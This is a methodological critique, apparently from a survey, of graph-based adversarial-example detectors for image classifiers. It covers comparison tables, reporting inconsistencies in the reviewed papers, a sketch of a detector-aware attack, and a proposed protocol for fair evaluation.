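Nwaigwe and colleagues compared a graph detector with detectors that score layers separately. Their graphs contain the connections with the highest relevance, and most of their tests used about 6,000 images. For the three large networks, the graphs covered only the last three fully connected layers, to keep the running time reasonable.

Random Subspace Analysis (RSA), one of the competing detectors, projects a layer's activations onto many small random subspaces, finds the nearest class average in each, and flags the image if the results disagree too much. The table compares RSA's AUC on CIFAR-10 with the AUC of the better of two graph detectors based on how many connections each unit has.

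| Network | Attack | Graph detector | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | PGD | 94.47% | 68.56% |
| MobileNet | Carlini-Wagner | 98.00% | 84.94% |
| VGG19 | PGD | 99.97% | 54.28% |
| VGG19 | Carlini-Wagner | 97.36% | 71.70% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | PGD | 99.05% | 98.89% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | Carlini-Wagner | 95.69% | 99.06% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | DeepFool | 88.54% | 98.59% |

Nwaigwe and colleagues conclude that their graph detectors outperform RSA. This is true for most combinations of model and attack, but on InceptionResNetV2, RSA did better against the Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square attacks.

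A detector can also fail to use a signal that the graph contains. On VGG19, a logistic regression on the same connection counts caught only 4% of Carlini-Wagner images, while the graph detector in the table had an AUC of 97.36%. Comparing graphs with other signals therefore requires testing more than one kind of classifier on each.

Another problem is that two of the baselines did far worse in this study than in other papers. LID was right only about half the time, although it did much better in the *GraN* and ML-LOO experiments. The log-odds noise test also had an accuracy near 50%, although its developers had reported detection rates above 90% at low FPRs. Nwaigwe and colleagues tried several settings for the noise test, then dropped it, partly because it was so slow. They take the result as a reason to doubt the test, but their setup could also have been at fault. A baseline with 50% accuracy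 is useful only after the researchers have reproduced its published result under the original conditions.

### No attacker who knew about the graphs

All the attacks used to test the provenance-graph detector targeted only the classifier. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and call attacking the classifier and detector together a crucial next step. Until someone does so, the high detection rates show only how well the detector catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it, as was true of the log-odds test's rates before that test failed.

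Such an attack looks feasible. The detector drops units whose activity is below a threshold, a step with no useful gradient. But the CIFAR-10 graphs were almost the same size whatever the attack, so an attacker could start by assuming that the same units stay in the graph. The mean and norm of each channel change smoothly with the image, and the share of zeros has a smooth approximation. The graph network that takes these values as input has ordinary gradients. An attacker could therefore backpropagate the detector's score to the pixels, then test the resulting image on the real detector.

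### Edges or activations

Even if the detector did well on all of these tests, it would be unclear whether the graph was responsible, because the experiments never separate the contribution of the edges from that of the activations stored at the nodes. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues list this as future work. They also refer to an appendix with results for other thresholds and graph networks, but the paper has no such appendix.

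The edges may contribute little, since the printed update rule doesn't use their weights. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel depends on every input channel. If nearly all channels stay in the graph, all the units in a layer have the same neighbours in the layer before it, so averaging over those neighbours gives every unit the same numbers. The graph network would then learn mainly from each unit's own activity and from layer averages.

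The simplest check is to put the node values in one long list and train an ordinary classifier on it, without the edges. With 2,330 nodes and the three summary values per node described in the paper, the list would have about 7,000 numbers. The paper's cost table gives 32 values per node, which would make it about 75,000. Either length is manageable.

### Cost and possible uses

The paper gives two very different running times for extracting a graph. For the CIFAR-10 network, its cost analysis gives 15 to 25 milliseconds when images are processed in batches, but its table of measurements gives 16 to 21 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long. A mistake in the units would explain this difference but not the one for EMBER, where the text gives 5 to 10 milliseconds and the table gives 24.64 seconds. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues probably measured the longer times, since their discussion of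 the table mentions tens of seconds per graph.

The file sizes disagree as well. The text gives 0.5 to 2 megabytes per CIFAR-10 graph, and the table gives 5.3.

If the longer times are right, they may explain the small test sets. Extracting graphs for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about two days, plus another two days for each attack. A detector-aware attack with 100 steps would need about half an hour per image if it rebuilt the graph at every step. An attacker could avoid most of this by keeping the graph fixed and recomputing only the node values, which takes little more computation than running the classifier.

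Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues recommend the method for offline audits, forensic analysis and incident response, where a delay is acceptable and an analyst may want a record to study. They don't claim that it is ready for live use. At 20 seconds each, 100 suspicious images would take about 33 minutes, which is reasonable for an investigation.

The case for archiving the graphs is weaker. For a fixed classifier, the image determines the graph, so an organisation could save the image and the classifier and extract the graph later. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes about 3 kilobytes, and its graph takes about 1,700 times as much. Storing graphs makes more sense when the organisation can't keep the original inputs, perhaps for privacy reasons, but a detailed record of activations may also reveal a good deal about an input.

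### Designing a fair experiment

The experiments with *GraphRectify* already have several features of a fair test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a budget of 8/255, detector-aware attacks, 1,024 test images and three random seeds. They also gave the detector trained from scratch the same data and training schedule as the one they transferred. A similar test of provenance graphs could work as follows:

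1. Choose one CIFAR-10 classifier and divide the 10,000 test images into 4,000 for training the detectors, 1,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for the final test. If a detector flags 1% of 5,000 clean images, the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 1.3%.
2. Attack the images with a budget of 8/255, and add smaller and larger budgets to show the trend. Include Carlini-Wagner at several confidence levels, and random noise as a control. Record how often each attack fools the classifier.
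3. Reproduce a published result for every baseline before using it, and give each detector the same number of attempts at tuning.
4. Compare supervised detectors with each other, using the same attacked images for training. Compare detectors trained on clean images separately. The provenance graph can enter both groups if the researchers also train a one-class version of it, which would then be a fair opponent for CIGA.
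5. Leave out one attack at a time. The transfer claim predicts that the provenance graph will lose less than the other detectors on the missing attack, so the size of each drop matters as well as the final score.
6. Set all thresholds on the 1,000 clean images, for FPRs of 1% and 5%, and report the TPR and the actual FPR on the test images.
7. Attack each detector directly with weighted, selective and orthogonal attacks, and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Report the bypass rate and the robust accuracy with detection.
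8. Measure the time, memory and storage per image on the same machine, including the cost of building the graph.

The choice of baselines decides what a win would mean:

| If the provenance graph clearly beats | then |
|---|---|
| A measure of differences between neighbouring pixels | looking inside the classifier helps |
| Confidence, energy and a small classifier on the logits | hidden layers add to what the output shows |
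| *GraN* and PASA | it improves on a gradient detector and a saliency detector |
| A logistic regression on the list of node values | relating units to each other helps |
| A neural network on the same list | arranging the values as a graph helps |
| The same graph with its edge weights shuffled | the classifier's actual wiring helps |

Two other cross-layer detectors belong in the test. *NIC* (2019) checks neighbouring layers against each other. In tests with 11 attacks and 13 classifiers, it reported detection above 90%, with an FPR below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet. Recovery Testing, from Yun and colleagues, was designed to add little computation. If either did as well as the provenance graph, following activity across layers could still be useful, but the graph would be a computationally heavy way to do it. The latent neighbourhood graph of Abusnaina and colleagues joins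 images instead of layers, so it could show how much a graph network gains from reference images alone.

The researchers test every detector on the same images, so they can compare the detectors image by image. Suppose that, among 1,000 attacked images, the provenance graph catches 30 that the neural network misses, and the neural network catches 10 that the graph misses. The TPRs differ by only two percentage points, but if the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

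Extracting each graph takes 16 to 21 seconds, so extracting graphs for all 10,000 images, clean and under seven attacks, would take between two and three weeks on one machine. Additional budgets and detector-aware attacks would take more time, so the researchers would probably need a faster extraction program first.
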